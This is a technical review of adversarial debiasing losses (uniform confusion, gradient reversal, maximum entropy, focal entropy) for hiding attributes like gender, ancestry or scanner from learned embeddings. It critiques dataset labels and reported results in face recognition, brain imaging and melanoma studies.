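| Age (0.79 to 0.74) | Ancestral origin | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| | Gender | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 88% |
| | Head direction | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 91% |
| Ancestral origin (0.94 to 0.95) | Age | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 92% |
| | Gender | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 98% |
| | Head direction | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 86% |
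| Gender (0.99 to 0.99) | Age | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 94% |
| | Ancestral origin | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 98% |
| | Head direction | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 95% |
| Head direction (0.84 to 0.84) | Age | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 93% |
| | Ancestral origin | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 78% |
| | Gender | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 86% |

Debiasing worked best for ancestral origin in the age estimator, where accuracy at predicting the attribute fell from 0.83 to 0.25, which is chance. It worked least well for ancestral origin in the head-direction network, where this accuracy fell only from 0.88 to 0.39. In nine of the twelve cases, accuracy after debiasing was within five percentage points of chance. Only the age estimator lost task accuracy. It lost five points, compared with less than one when gender was the only attribute removed. In a later benchmark, adversarial training reduced accuracy on the benchmark's tasks.

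The last column is the share of the baseline's advantage over chance that disappeared. For gender in the age estimator, it is

$$\frac{0.99 - 0.56}{0.99 - 0.50} = \frac{0.43}{0.49} = 88\% .$$

This percentage measures accuracy, which doesn't determine how much information about gender remains in the embedding. An accuracy of 0.56 could mean that the classifier does slightly better than chance on every face, or that it identifies gender with certainty for 12% of faces and guesses on the rest, because $0.12 + 0.88 \times 0.5 = 0.56$. In the second case, the embedding would still reveal the gender of about one person in eight.

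The baseline and blind columns may also use different measures of accuracy for age, which would make the age percentages wrong. The chance level of 0.08 implies 12 or 13 age bands, with only the exact band counted as correct. Alvi and colleagues' definition of age accuracy also counts neighbouring bands, which would make random guessing right more than 20% of the time. The blind accuracies of 0.12 would then be well below chance, so they probably use exact bands. But baseline accuracies of up to 0.70 would be surprisingly high for exact bands, since a network trained to estimate age reached only 0.79 even with neighbouring bands counted.

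### Adversary or fresh attacker?

The most important uncertainty is which classifiers produced the blind accuracies. The caption describes the baseline accuracies as those of "the best classifiers that can be learned" from the embedding. These must be separately trained attackers, since the baseline has no adversary. The caption describes the blind accuracies only as those after JLU. The text presents the table as a summary of a figure that plots accuracy "during the training procedure", which suggests that the blind accuracies are those of the adversaries.

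If so, the two columns are not comparable. The encoder was trained against those particular adversaries, so a new classifier trained on the finished embedding could still predict the protected attribute, as Elazar and Goldberg found with text the same year.

The measured leakage also depends on the type of classifier. Each adversary was probably a single linear layer on top of the embedding, and even a freshly trained linear attacker could miss a lot of leakage, as it did in the face-recognition test by Öztürk and colleagues. The table therefore shows only that one set of classifiers failed, and the true leakage could be considerably higher.

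### The ancestral-origin labels

The ancestry results also depend on the labels in *Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild* (LAOFIW), the collection that Alvi and colleagues built for this work. They searched Bing for images using 43 origin terms, such as "German" and "Polish", combined with "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", and got 20,000 images. After removing duplicates, they sorted the remaining 14,000 by hand into sub-Saharan African, Indian, European and East Asian groups. The collection has roughly equal numbers of men and women, and more than a third of the faces are not looking straight ahead.

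Neither step establishes anyone's ancestry. A search for "German man" returns pictures that a search engine associates with those words, and a German citizen can have ancestors from anywhere. Sorting by eye then records what the sorters thought a face looked like. Alvi and colleagues do not report how many people sorted the pictures or how often they agreed. They chose the four groups because they were visually distinct, which leaves no obvious place for people from the Middle East or North Africa, indigenous Americans, or people of mixed ancestry. They call one group "Europe" in the description of the data but "Western Europe" in the abstract, although one of the search terms was "Polish".

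In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested how consistent such labels are. They trained a classifier on each of four face collections with similar racial categories and tested it on held-out faces from the same collection. The LAOFIW classifier had the lowest accuracy, 80.9%, compared with 85.7% to 93.0% for the others. LAOFIW also had the fewest images, so inconsistent labels may not be the only reason. Alvi and colleagues' own classifier reached 94%, perhaps because it started from a network trained on faces.

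Khan and Fu then applied all four classifiers to small samples of faces from eight ethnic groups. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Agreement was almost complete for Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much lower for Ethiopians (0.58), Filipinos (0.47) and the Baloch of western South Asia (0.35). Khan and Fu conclude that the categories partly encode stereotypes and exclude people who do not fit them.

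An adversary trained on LAOFIW learns the dataset's four categories of ancestral origin, so the encoder learns to hide only those. The blind age estimator's score of 0.25 for ancestral origin therefore applies only to those categories and to faces from an image search. The embedding could still distinguish ethnic groups within a category, such as Ethiopians from Gambians, and the experiment would not detect this.

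## Why push the adversary toward uniform output instead of wrong answers?

Alvi and colleagues preferred a uniform target to gradient reversal because reversal penalises correct classifications, while a uniform target makes the adversary equally uninformative about every group. This matters because an adversary that is always wrong reveals as much as one that is always right. If a classifier labels every woman "man" and every man "woman", swapping the labels gives a perfect gender classifier.

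### The gradients compared

Suppose an adversary for two groups assigns a member of group 1 probability $q_1$ of belonging to group 1. Under gradient reversal, the encoder minimises $\log q_1$, and the gradient with respect to the adversary's score for group 1 is $1 - q_1$. Under the confusion loss, the gradient is $q_1 - \tfrac12$. Image generators are often trained with a third option, inverted labels, which here would train the encoder as if the person belonged to group 2 and give a gradient of $q_1$. A positive gradient means that training lowers the score for group 1.

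| Adversary's output | Reversal | Inverted labels | Confusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

When the adversary correctly outputs (0.9, 0.1), there is plenty of information to remove, yet reversal gives only a weak push. At (0.99, 0.01) the gap between the two methods is wider, with a push of 0.01 from reversal and 0.49 from the confusion loss. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* that the reversed gradient vanishes early in training because the adversary learns quickly.

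When the adversary outputs (0.5, 0.5), it is at chance and the confusion loss has zero gradient. Gradient reversal still has a gradient of magnitude 0.5 on each logit. It pushes the two groups in opposite directions with equal strength, so an encoder that can tell the groups apart from the images will move their embeddings past each other. The gradient fails to reach the embedding only if the adversary's weights are zero.

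When the adversary outputs (0.1, 0.9), it is confidently wrong. Gradient reversal pushes the output further towards (0, 1), while the confusion loss pushes it back towards (0.5, 0.5).

Inverted labels solve weak early gradients but also push the adversary past uniform output towards wrong answers. The 2017 paper warns that this leads to oscillation when the embeddings of both domains can move, because the adversary can flip the sign of its prediction. Its own method uses inverted labels but keeps one domain's embeddings fixed and moves only the other's towards them. An encoder that hides gender usually processes everybody's faces with the same weights, so neither group's embeddings stay fixed. *Domain Confused Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) warns of a similar failure with gradient reversal, in which the encoder learns a trivial solution whose features merely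 flip the domain predictions.

### The case for reversal

With a perfect adversary, reversal is better justified in theory. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows that for a fixed encoder, the best adversary outputs the true probability of each group given the embedding. Its average loss then equals the attribute's entropy given the embedding, so raising that loss removes information about the attribute from the embedding.

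The reversed gradient is also exactly the gradient of this remaining entropy. The best adversary already minimises the loss that the encoder is raising, so a small change to its weights has no first-order effect on that loss, and the encoder can treat the weights as fixed. With the uniform losses, the adversary minimises a different loss from the encoder's, so changes to its weights can change the encoder's loss in ways that the gradient ignores.

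The argument for a uniform target therefore depends on the adversary being imperfect or out of date. It nearly always is, because training updates it only a limited number of times between encoder steps.

### Maximum-entropy adversarial learning

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, developed the uniform target into a method called maximum-entropy adversarial representation learning. They describe training as a game with three players: the encoder, the task classifier and the adversary. The adversary minimises its usual cross-entropy. The encoder and the task classifier together minimise

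$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, U), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, U) = \log D - H(q),$$

where $q$ is the adversary's output, $U$ is the uniform distribution over $D$ groups, and $H(q)$ is the entropy of the output. Minimising the divergence maximises the entropy. In Xie and colleagues' game the encoder gains whatever the adversary loses, which makes it a zero-sum game. Here the two have competing but different objectives, so the game is not zero-sum.

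Roy and Boddeti illustrate the difference with three groups. If a person belongs to group 1, the adversary's loss is the same for the outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), because it depends only on the probability of the true group. But the first output gives group 3 three times the probability of group 2, and its entropy is 1.01 nats, compared with 1.10 for the second.

At the first output, reversal gives gradients of 0.67, −0.17 and −0.50 for the three scores. Training moves against the gradient, so reversal lowers the score for group 1 and raises the other two, with the larger increase going to group 3, which already had the highest score. The entropy term gives −0.03, −0.13 and 0.16, so it barely changes the score for group 1, raises the score for group 2 and lowers the score for group 3. With more than two groups, reversal can therefore make the adversary more certain about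 the wrong groups even before it becomes confidently wrong overall.

Like the confusion loss, the entropy term needs no attribute labels. Roy and Boddeti note that this is useful when the encoder must be trained without sensitive labels for privacy reasons, or when most of the data has no such labels. For example, a company could train the adversary on photographs of a few thousand volunteers who stated their gender, then train the encoder on photographs of all its customers. Reversal can't use the unlabelled photographs, because its gradient depends on the true group.

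### What happens at equilibrium

Roy and Boddeti's first theorem restates Xie and colleagues' result that the best adversary outputs the true probability of each group given the embedding. A corollary shows that when the attribute is independent of the task, the best encoder makes the adversary's output uniform without reducing task performance. If the attribute and the task are related, the two terms of the loss cannot both reach their optimum, and $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between them.

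An equilibrium is only useful if training reaches it, so Roy and Boddeti tested convergence by reducing each player to a single weight and plotting how the weights move from a starting point near zero. They report that, with the task classifier's weight fixed at zero, reversal rotates around the equilibrium without converging, while entropy maximisation converges to it. Both converged with a different form of adversary.

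In their game all the samples have the same input, so the embedding can never reveal the attribute. A small change gives the encoder something to hide. Let group A have the input $x = +1$ and group B $x = -1$. The encoder computes $z = wx$, and the adversary assigns group A the probability $\sigma(vz)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Everybody's true group then receives the probability $\sigma(wv)$. If both weights change at once in very small steps, reversal gives

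$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \bigl(1-\sigma(wv)\bigr)\,w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -\bigl(1-\sigma(wv)\bigr)\,v .$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $w$, then adding the results, gives zero, so $w^2 + v^2$ is constant and the two weights move around a circle. Suppose they start at $w = 1$ and $v = 0$. The adversary learns a positive weight, and the encoder lowers $w$ in response. When $w$ reaches zero, the groups coincide and removal is complete. But $v$ is now 1, and although the adversary's output is (0.5, 0.5), gradient reversal still pushes the encoder with a strength of 0.5. The encoder's weight becomes negative and the groups separate again, with their sides swapped. The adversary then has to flip the sign of its weight, and the cycle continues. With finite steps, the circle slowly widens.

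Under the confusion loss the adversary's equation stays the same, but the encoder's becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\bigl(\sigma(wv)-\tfrac12\bigr)\,v .$$

The bracket has the same sign as $wv$, so $w$ always moves towards zero and stops there. The adversary keeps a positive weight but has nothing left to detect. The entropy term has the same sign as the confusion loss, so it also converges.

Neither calculation proves that real networks, which have millions of weights, will behave like this, but instability is a problem in practice. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) found that a version trained by simultaneous gradient steps was highly unstable on most of its datasets, despite repeated attempts with different settings. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) tested an adversarial debiasing method on income predictions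 from census records. The gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions averaged 16.3 percentage points, with a spread of 7.5 between runs. The paper's own penalty, which uses no adversary, left a gap of 2.1 points with a spread of 0.9.

### Two directions of divergence

The confusion loss of Tzeng and colleagues and the entropy term of Roy and Boddeti both reach their minimum at a uniform output, but they measure the distance from it in opposite directions. Up to a constant, the confusion loss is $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, q)$, while the entropy term is $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, U)$. Their gradients with respect to the score of group $d$ are

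$$q_d - \frac1D \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_d\bigl(\log q_d + H(q)\bigr).$$

The confusion loss and the entropy term have similar gradients when the adversary is unsure, but the gradients differ more as it becomes confident. When the adversary outputs (0.9, 0.1), the gradient with respect to each of its logits has magnitude 0.40 for the confusion loss and 0.20 for the entropy term. At (0.999, 0.001), the confusion loss gives 0.499, close to its maximum of 0.5, while the entropy term gives only 0.007 and gradient reversal gives 0.001.

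This is because the two directions average over different distributions. $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, q)$ weights every group equally, so a group with probability 0.001 contributes a large penalty. $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, U)$ weights each group by the adversary's own output, so such a group contributes almost nothing, and the loss cannot exceed $\log D$. For two groups, the gradient of the entropy term peaks at about 0.22, when the adversary's output is roughly (0.82, 0.18), and falls towards zero on either side.

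The entropy term therefore fixes reversal's overshooting but largely keeps its weak gradient when the adversary is confident. This weakness matters most at the start of debiasing, when a pretrained encoder may separate the groups almost perfectly. The confusion loss gives a strong gradient at that point, but it also gives one on faces where the adversary is confident because of some quirk or a wrong label. The entropy term gives a weaker gradient on those faces.

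Alvi and colleagues do not specify the direction of their divergence. This omission therefore matters to anyone reproducing their work. With the same $\alpha$, the encoder's gradient at (0.999, 0.001) differs about seventyfold between the two directions, so a value of $\alpha$ tuned for one may be quite wrong for the other.

### The experiments

Roy and Boddeti compared their maximum-entropy method with Xie and colleagues' reversal method on artificial data, photographs and financial records. They froze each encoder after training it and then trained a new attacker, so their method's leakage figures do not depend on the adversary the encoder had learned to confuse.

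On artificial data, where each point had a shape to predict and a colour to hide, the attacker identified the colour with 63% accuracy after entropy training and 70% after reversal. Guessing would score 50%, so both encoders leaked the colour. The difference between them comes from a single small example.

The clearest result on real images comes from Extended Yale B, a set of photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. The task was to recognise the person while hiding the lighting direction. An attacker could identify the lighting from the raw images with 96% accuracy. This fell to 57% with reversal and 40% with maximum entropy, while accuracy at recognising people was 89% for both. Klein and Nabi's later comparison lists 57% for both methods, probably a copying error, because Sadeghi and colleagues, who share an author with the original paper, also give 40% for maximum entropy.

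Random guessing would identify the lighting 20% of the time, so 40% is still twice chance. Identity and lighting are independent in this dataset, so in principle an encoder could remove all information about lighting without making people harder to recognise. Sadeghi and colleagues came close by calculating the best encoder directly instead of training the encoder and adversary in turn. Their method reduced the attacker's accuracy to 20% and recognised people with 86% accuracy. The remaining leakage under maximum entropy must therefore come from the training or the choice of encoder, not from a conflict between recognising people and hiding the lighting.

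The results on financial records are much weaker. On Adult, a collection of census records used to predict income, the attacker's accuracy for gender was 67.7% after reversal and 65.5% after entropy training. Roy and Boddeti count this as an improvement. But about two-thirds of the people in the data are men, and Sadeghi and colleagues' table implies that always guessing "man" would score 67.4%. Scoring below that guess is a shortcoming of the attacker and does not show that the embedding contains less information. Accuracy after reversal was already within 0.3 points of the guess, so the test had almost no room to show an improvement. Xie and colleagues had described their own attackers' accuracy on the fairness datasets as similar to that of guessing the majority.

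The German credit results are even harder to trust. Roy and Boddeti report 86.3% accuracy at predicting credit ratings after entropy training, compared with 74.4% for reversal, and a fall in the attacker's accuracy from 80.2% to 72.7%. Sadeghi and colleagues later reported 72.5% for credit and 80.0% for the attacker, which removes the advantage on both measures. The raw-data results are 87% for credit and 80% for the protected attribute in the first paper, but the two numbers are swapped in the second. The protected attribute is also different, gender in the first and age in the second. At least one set of figures must be wrong, and the later one fits better with the other methods, which all scored between 72% and 75% for credit.

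The largest gap between the methods appeared on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, grouped into 20 broader categories such as fish or flowers. The encoder had to reveal the category and hide the class. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) lists figures from earlier papers. Reversal reached 74% accuracy for the category, but the attacker identified the class with 80% accuracy. With maximum entropy, the figures were 71% and 16%.

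Roy and Boddeti give 1% as the ideal accuracy for the attacker, since there are 100 classes, but no useful encoder could achieve it. Each category contains five classes, so an attacker who knows the category can guess the class correctly a fifth of the time. If the category is correct for 71% of pictures, this alone gives an accuracy of about 14%. The attacker's 16% is only slightly higher, so maximum entropy removed nearly everything it could have removed without hurting the task, at least as far as this attacker could detect.

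Overall, a uniform target did better than reversal in the image experiments, by a wide margin in one case. But those experiments used the entropy term, not the confusion loss that Alvi and colleagues adapted from Tzeng and colleagues. Judging by the gradients, the confusion loss should do at least as well against a confident adversary, but none of these experiments compares it with the entropy term.

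### When the groups differ in size

Unlike reversal, a uniform target causes a problem when the groups differ in size. In the earlier example, where 80% of the faces are men's, the best adversary on an uninformative embedding outputs 0.8 for "man", not 0.5. According to Roy and Boddeti's corollary, the output will be uniform, which contradicts their own theorem in this case. In the appendix proof, they optimise the encoder against a fixed adversary but don't check whether a uniform output would still be the adversary's best answer afterwards. It would be only if the groups were the same size, and in Adult they are not.

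This does not by itself make the confusion loss wrong. Let $q(z)$ be the probability of "man" given the embedding $z$, and write the confusion loss as

$$f(q) = -\tfrac12\bigl[\ln q + \ln(1-q)\bigr].$$

However the encoder arranges the faces, the average of $q(z)$ must be 0.8, since that is the share of men. The function $f$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

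$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(q(Z))\bigr] \;\ge\; f\bigl(\mathbb{E}[q(Z)]\bigr) = f(0.8) = 0.916 .$$

The two sides are equal only if $q(z)$ is 0.8 everywhere, which means the embedding is independent of gender. If $q(z)$ is instead 0.7 for half of the faces and 0.9 for the other half, the average loss is 0.992. So if the adversary is always optimal, independence still minimises the loss, but the minimum is 0.916 instead of $\ln 2 = 0.693$.

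The problem arises when the encoder is trained against a fixed adversary. Suppose the adversary's score for "man" is $\ln 4 + 0.5z$, where $z$ is one coordinate of the embedding and the small weight of 0.5 comes from chance patterns in the training data. At $z = 0$ the output is 0.8, and the gradient of the confusion loss with respect to the score is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ for both men and women, so the encoder can lower the loss by moving every face in the same direction. Once every face reaches $z = -2.77$, the adversary outputs 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

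That is below the minimum of 0.916 for a correct adversary, but only because this adversary is now out of date. Retraining raises its constant term from 1.39 to 2.77, its output returns to 0.8, and the encoder starts moving the faces again. The embedding can drift like this throughout training without losing any information about gender, and the task classifier has to keep adjusting to it.

If the embedding does contain information, the useful part of the gradient is mixed with the drift. Suppose the adversary's output for "man" averages 0.85 on men's faces and 0.60 on women's. The average gradient is then 0.35 for men and 0.10 for women, so both groups move in the same direction. The 0.25 difference between the gradients brings the groups closer together, while the shared 0.10 shifts both equally.

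Reversal causes no such drift. At an output of 0.8, each man's face pushes the score for "man" down by 0.2 and each woman's face pushes it up by 0.8. With four men to every woman, these pushes cancel exactly.

### Correcting for group size

The inverse-frequency weights that Alvi and colleagues used remove the drift. The weighted adversary no longer estimates the true probability of each group. It estimates what the probability would be if the groups were equally large:

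$$q(z) = \frac{p(z \mid \text{man})}{p(z \mid \text{man}) + p(z \mid \text{woman})} .$$

The optimal adversary's output is 0.5 for every face exactly when men and women have the same distribution of embeddings. The confusion loss then reaches 0.693 only at independence, where its gradient is zero and the adversary's output is uniform, as the corollary states.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) builds the same correction into a different adversarial loss. It averages the adversary's errors within each group before adding the averages. In the simplest form of this loss, the adversary maximises the share of men it labels "man" plus the share of women it labels "woman", minus 1. Labelling everybody "man" scores $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, however many men there are.

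This score also limits how unfair any later classifier can be. Suppose a lender uses the embedding to approve 60% of men and 45% of women. An adversary could copy the lender's classifier and label everyone it approves "man". It would score $0.60 + 0.55 - 1 = 0.15$, which equals the gap in approval rates. The best adversary scores at least as much, so if it scores only 0.02, no yes-or-no classifier that uses the embedding can have a gap of more than two percentage points. The guarantee requires the best adversary, and a trained network only approximates it. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) recommends a similar measure for attackers, because plain accuracy makes a constant guess look good when one group is much larger.

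The alternative is to leave the adversary unweighted and change the encoder's target from uniform to the group shares. The encoder then minimises the cross-entropy $-0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q)$, whose gradient with respect to the adversary's logit is $q - 0.8$. This gradient is zero when the adversary outputs 0.8, so the loss does not change an uninformative embedding. The minimum loss is 0.500, the entropy of an 80/20 split, and with the best adversary the encoder can reach it only by making the embedding independent of the protected attribute.

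Both corrections have the same ideal solution, but they differ when the adversary is imperfect. If a group makes up 1% of the data, an unweighted adversary can achieve a low loss while learning almost nothing about that group, which gives the encoder little training signal to hide it. Weighting makes the small group count as much as the large one. It also makes training noisier, because a handful of faces supplies half of the adversary's gradient, and a few wrong labels among them can seriously distort it. For a protected attribute, the small group is often the one that most needs protection, so weighting is usually the better default, with the group shares as a fallback when the smallest group has too few examples to learn from.

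## How has the loss been implemented since?

Researchers have since used the uniform-confusion loss mainly in face recognition and medical imaging, and its formula has hardly changed. They have moved the adversary to other layers and used several adversaries for one attribute. A method called focal entropy replaces the uniform target with an uneven one. Some systems described as adversarial debiasing use a reversed classification loss instead.

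### Face recognition

A face-recognition system usually stores one embedding, or descriptor, per person and compares descriptors to decide whether two photographs show the same face. Retraining the network takes a lot of computation and requires recomputing every stored descriptor from the original photographs. In *PASS*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021) kept the network unchanged and trained a single linear layer with a simple nonlinearity to convert existing descriptors from 512 numbers to 256.

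PASS uses an ensemble of three or four adversaries for each attribute, all small networks with two hidden layers. The add-on's debiasing loss is the confusion loss of whichever adversary it has fooled least:

$$L_{\text{deb}} = \max_{k}\left(-\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\log q_d^{(k)}\right),$$

where $q_d^{(k)}$ is the probability that adversary $k$ gives to group $d$. The paper describes the adversaries' outputs as sigmoids in one place and softmax in another. Only softmax suits this formula. Sigmoid outputs need not sum to 1, so the add-on could minimise the loss by pushing all of them to 1.

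Training has four stages. The first trains the add-on together with a classifier that identifies people, and the second trains the adversaries from scratch on the new descriptors. The third freezes the adversaries and updates the add-on using the identity loss plus a weighted $L_{\text{deb}}$. The fourth retrains one adversary until it reaches a set accuracy or a maximum number of steps. The last two stages alternate, with a different adversary retrained each time, and after a fixed number of rounds all the adversaries restart from random weights.

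Retraining one adversary at a time helps prevent the add-on from hiding gender by moving it between parts of the descriptor. If all the adversaries were retrained together, they could learn to detect gender in one part, then lose that ability after the add-on moved the information to a second part. The add-on could then move it back undetected. An adversary that stays frozen still detects gender in the first part.

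Retraining the adversaries in turn hid gender much better than retraining them all together. A new attacker predicted gender with 82.1% accuracy from the original descriptors of ArcFace, a leading face-recognition network. Accuracy fell to 81.8% when the adversaries were retrained together and to 73.7% when they were retrained in turn. Chance is 50%, so even the better schedule left about three-quarters of the attacker's advantage over guessing. The attacker had the same hidden layers as the adversaries, and a stronger one might have predicted gender more accurately.

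The effect on recognition was mixed. At a threshold that wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of different people, the share of true matches the system recognised fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, and the gap between men and women grew from 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points. With a second network, Crystalface, and a threshold ten times stricter, the gap shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2, but only because the rate fell more for men (from 83.6% to 75.1%) than for women (from 80.6% to 74.9%).

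### Brain scans

Dinsdale and colleagues tested removing scanner information from networks that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. With three scanners, a classifier identified which scanner produced a scan with 96% accuracy after ordinary training and 34% after the removal; random guessing would give 33%. With 16 scanners, some of which had only 27 training scans, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 6.4%, also close to chance.

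These figures come from a fairly weak test, because it further trained the adversary used in training instead of training a new classifier from scratch. The 34% is also hard to interpret, because about 84% of the test scans came from one scanner, and a classifier that always predicted that scanner would have an overall accuracy of 84%. The 34% is probably an average of the accuracies for each scanner, or the classifier was trained on batches that overrepresented the small datasets.

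Dinsdale and colleagues also trained the same network with gradient reversal on data from two scanners. The adversary identified the scanner with 7.2% accuracy, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A uniform target is meant to prevent this kind of reliably wrong output.

The adversary's position matters in a U-Net, a network that outlines tissues in an image. A U-Net compresses the image to a narrow bottleneck and then expands it again, while skip connections carry fine detail around the bottleneck. With the adversary at the bottleneck, a separate classifier could still identify the scanner from the last convolutional layer with 100% accuracy. Moving the adversary to that layer reduced the accuracy to 51%, about chance for two scanners, and improved the outlines. *ImUnity* (2021), which redraws scans from different hospitals so that they look alike, attaches its adversary at the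 bottleneck. Its network has no skip connections, so any scanner information in the output must pass through the bottleneck.

Removing a continuous attribute such as age requires another adjustment. Dinsdale and colleagues divided age into one-year bins, but ordinary cross-entropy would penalize a prediction of 65 for a 66-year-old as much as a prediction of 20. So they trained the adversary to match a bell curve around the true age, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and kept the encoder's target uniform over the bins. The adversary's average error on the UK Biobank dataset rose from 3.3 to 17.5 years. Always predicting about 62 would have given a much smaller error, since Biobank's volunteers were all middle-aged or older. The encoder had made this adversary predict age badly, which doesn't prove that the age information was gone.

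### Skin lesions

In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) applied JLU to melanoma classifiers. Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious lesion with a pen or photograph it beside a ruler, and a classifier can learn to treat the ink or the ruler as a sign of cancer. To reproduce this bias, the researchers removed harmless lesions with markings from the training data and duplicated melanomas with markings, then did the same for rulers. The test set had 130 lesions, each with and without the marking or ruler.

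They compared the confusion loss with a hybrid of confusion loss and gradient reversal, and with Kim and colleagues' method, which combines gradient reversal with a term that raises the entropy of the adversary's output. The table gives the AUC on lesions with the marking or ruler present. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion, so guessing gives 0.5.

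| Training | Surgical markings | Rulers |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Reversal with entropy term | 0.957 | 0.874 |
| Confusion loss | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Confusion loss with reversal | 0.949 | 0.958 |

The standard deviations over six runs were between 0.013 and 0.031. The confusion loss clearly helped with rulers, but its gain of 0.015 on markings could be noise. No method did best on both, and the paper doesn't explain why.

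A second experiment removed information about the camera, using image size as a stand-in for the camera model. Across 25 combinations of five network architectures and five test sets, the confusion loss raised AUC in 18, while Kim and colleagues' method raised it in 10. The confusion loss lowered AUC on all five test sets with ResNet-101, so a gain with one architecture is weak evidence of a gain with another.

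Skin tone was harder because the main training collection has no labels for it. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, generated labels from the images. Their algorithm takes eight small patches near the edges of a picture, picks the lightest, and computes

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L-50}{b}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi},$$

where $L$ is lightness and $b$ runs from blue to yellow. Fixed thresholds then convert this angle to the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. On images with human labels, the algorithm came within one type of the label 61% of the time. Picking a type at random would do so a third to a half of the time. It also labelled too many pictures as the darkest type, apparently because it mistook dim lighting for dark skin.

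Even with these labels, the confusion loss raised AUC on all five test sets, including from 0.768 to 0.809 on photographs from South Korea. Hiding skin tone may not have been the cause. Hiding the camera had improved four of the same five results from the same baseline, and an adversary trained on the skin-tone labels partly learns to detect lighting, so both experiments may have removed some of the same variation in image quality. The researchers call for further analysis to confirm that the gains come from removing the intended bias.

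### Focal entropy

A uniform target makes little sense when the attribute has many values and the task depends on some of them. Klein and Nabi replaced it with a target that concentrates on the values most similar to the true one. In CIFAR-100, for example, the encoder should reveal a picture's category but hide its class, so the adversary should confuse a trout with other fish, and whether it also confuses a trout with a tulip matters less.

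For each input, the method selects the $k$ most similar of the $N$ groups, using either known labels or a classifier's scores. The target probabilities are

$$\tau_{\text{similar}} = \frac{N-k}{kN}, \qquad \tau_{\text{other}} = \frac{k}{(N-k)N}.$$

With $N = 100$ and $k = 5$, as on CIFAR-100, each similar class gets 0.19 and each other class about 0.0005, so the similar classes have 95% of the total. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes an equal split between the two sets. An equal split would give each similar class 0.10. The encoder minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\tau)$, the same direction as in Roy and Boddeti's method, so the gradient is again weak when the adversary is confident.

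The version that Klein and Nabi describe for training gives anyone reproducing the method a third target to choose from. It adds two divergences from uniform, one computed within the similar classes and the other within the rest. If the probabilities within each set are rescaled to sum to 1, as a divergence requires, this loss doesn't control how much probability goes to each set.

The network also provides a separate embedding for private information. Its encoder splits near the end into two streams, which produce a target embedding and a residual embedding. One classifier predicts the task from the target embedding, and another predicts the protected attribute from the residual. Two adversaries try to predict the attribute from the target embedding and the task from the residual. The encoder applies focal entropy to the first adversary and a plain uniform target to the second. A decoder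 reconstructs the image from both embeddings, so the residual, which is discarded after training, can hold details of identity.

On CIFAR-100, replacing plain entropy with focal entropy raised accuracy on the category from 70% to 82%, while the attacker's accuracy on the class stayed at 16%. This is likely because a uniform target over all 100 classes trains the encoder to hide the category too, which conflicts with the task. If the five similar classes are the ones that share a category, the focal target trains it to hide only which of the five is correct. Knowing the category for 82% of pictures and guessing among its five classes would score 16.4%, so this attacker found nothing beyond the category. Sadeghi and colleagues' directly computed encoder had already come close, with 80% accuracy on the category and 16% for the attacker.

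On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict attributes such as smiling while hiding which of 10,177 people was in the picture. The attacker identified the person 75.1% of the time without the adversarial loss, 6.1% with plain entropy and 0.7% with focal entropy. An attacker with about twice the capacity reached 0.9%. Guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time, so 0.7% is still about seventy times chance. Task accuracy was 90% with either form of entropy.

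Klein and Nabi attribute the improvement to a change in the adversary's mistakes. With plain entropy, it tended to misclassify each person as one particular other person, a one-to-one swap that can be reversed. With focal entropy, it misclassified many people as the same few, which destroys information. Leakage went up and down as $k$ changed and was lowest at about 16, so $k$ needs tuning for each dataset.

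The results on Adult census records don't test focal entropy, because $k$ equals the number of groups, which leaves the "other" set empty and reduces the loss to plain entropy. The reported attacker accuracy for gender is 62%, again below the 67.4% from always guessing "man". In a separate fairness test on Adult, men's and women's rates of positive predictions still differed by 13 percentage points, so the embedding was not independent of gender.

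### The German credit figures

Klein and Nabi list an attacker accuracy of 80% for Roy and Boddeti's method on German credit, instead of the 72.7% originally reported. They probably copied the 80% from Sadeghi and colleagues, whose paper they name as a source for their table.

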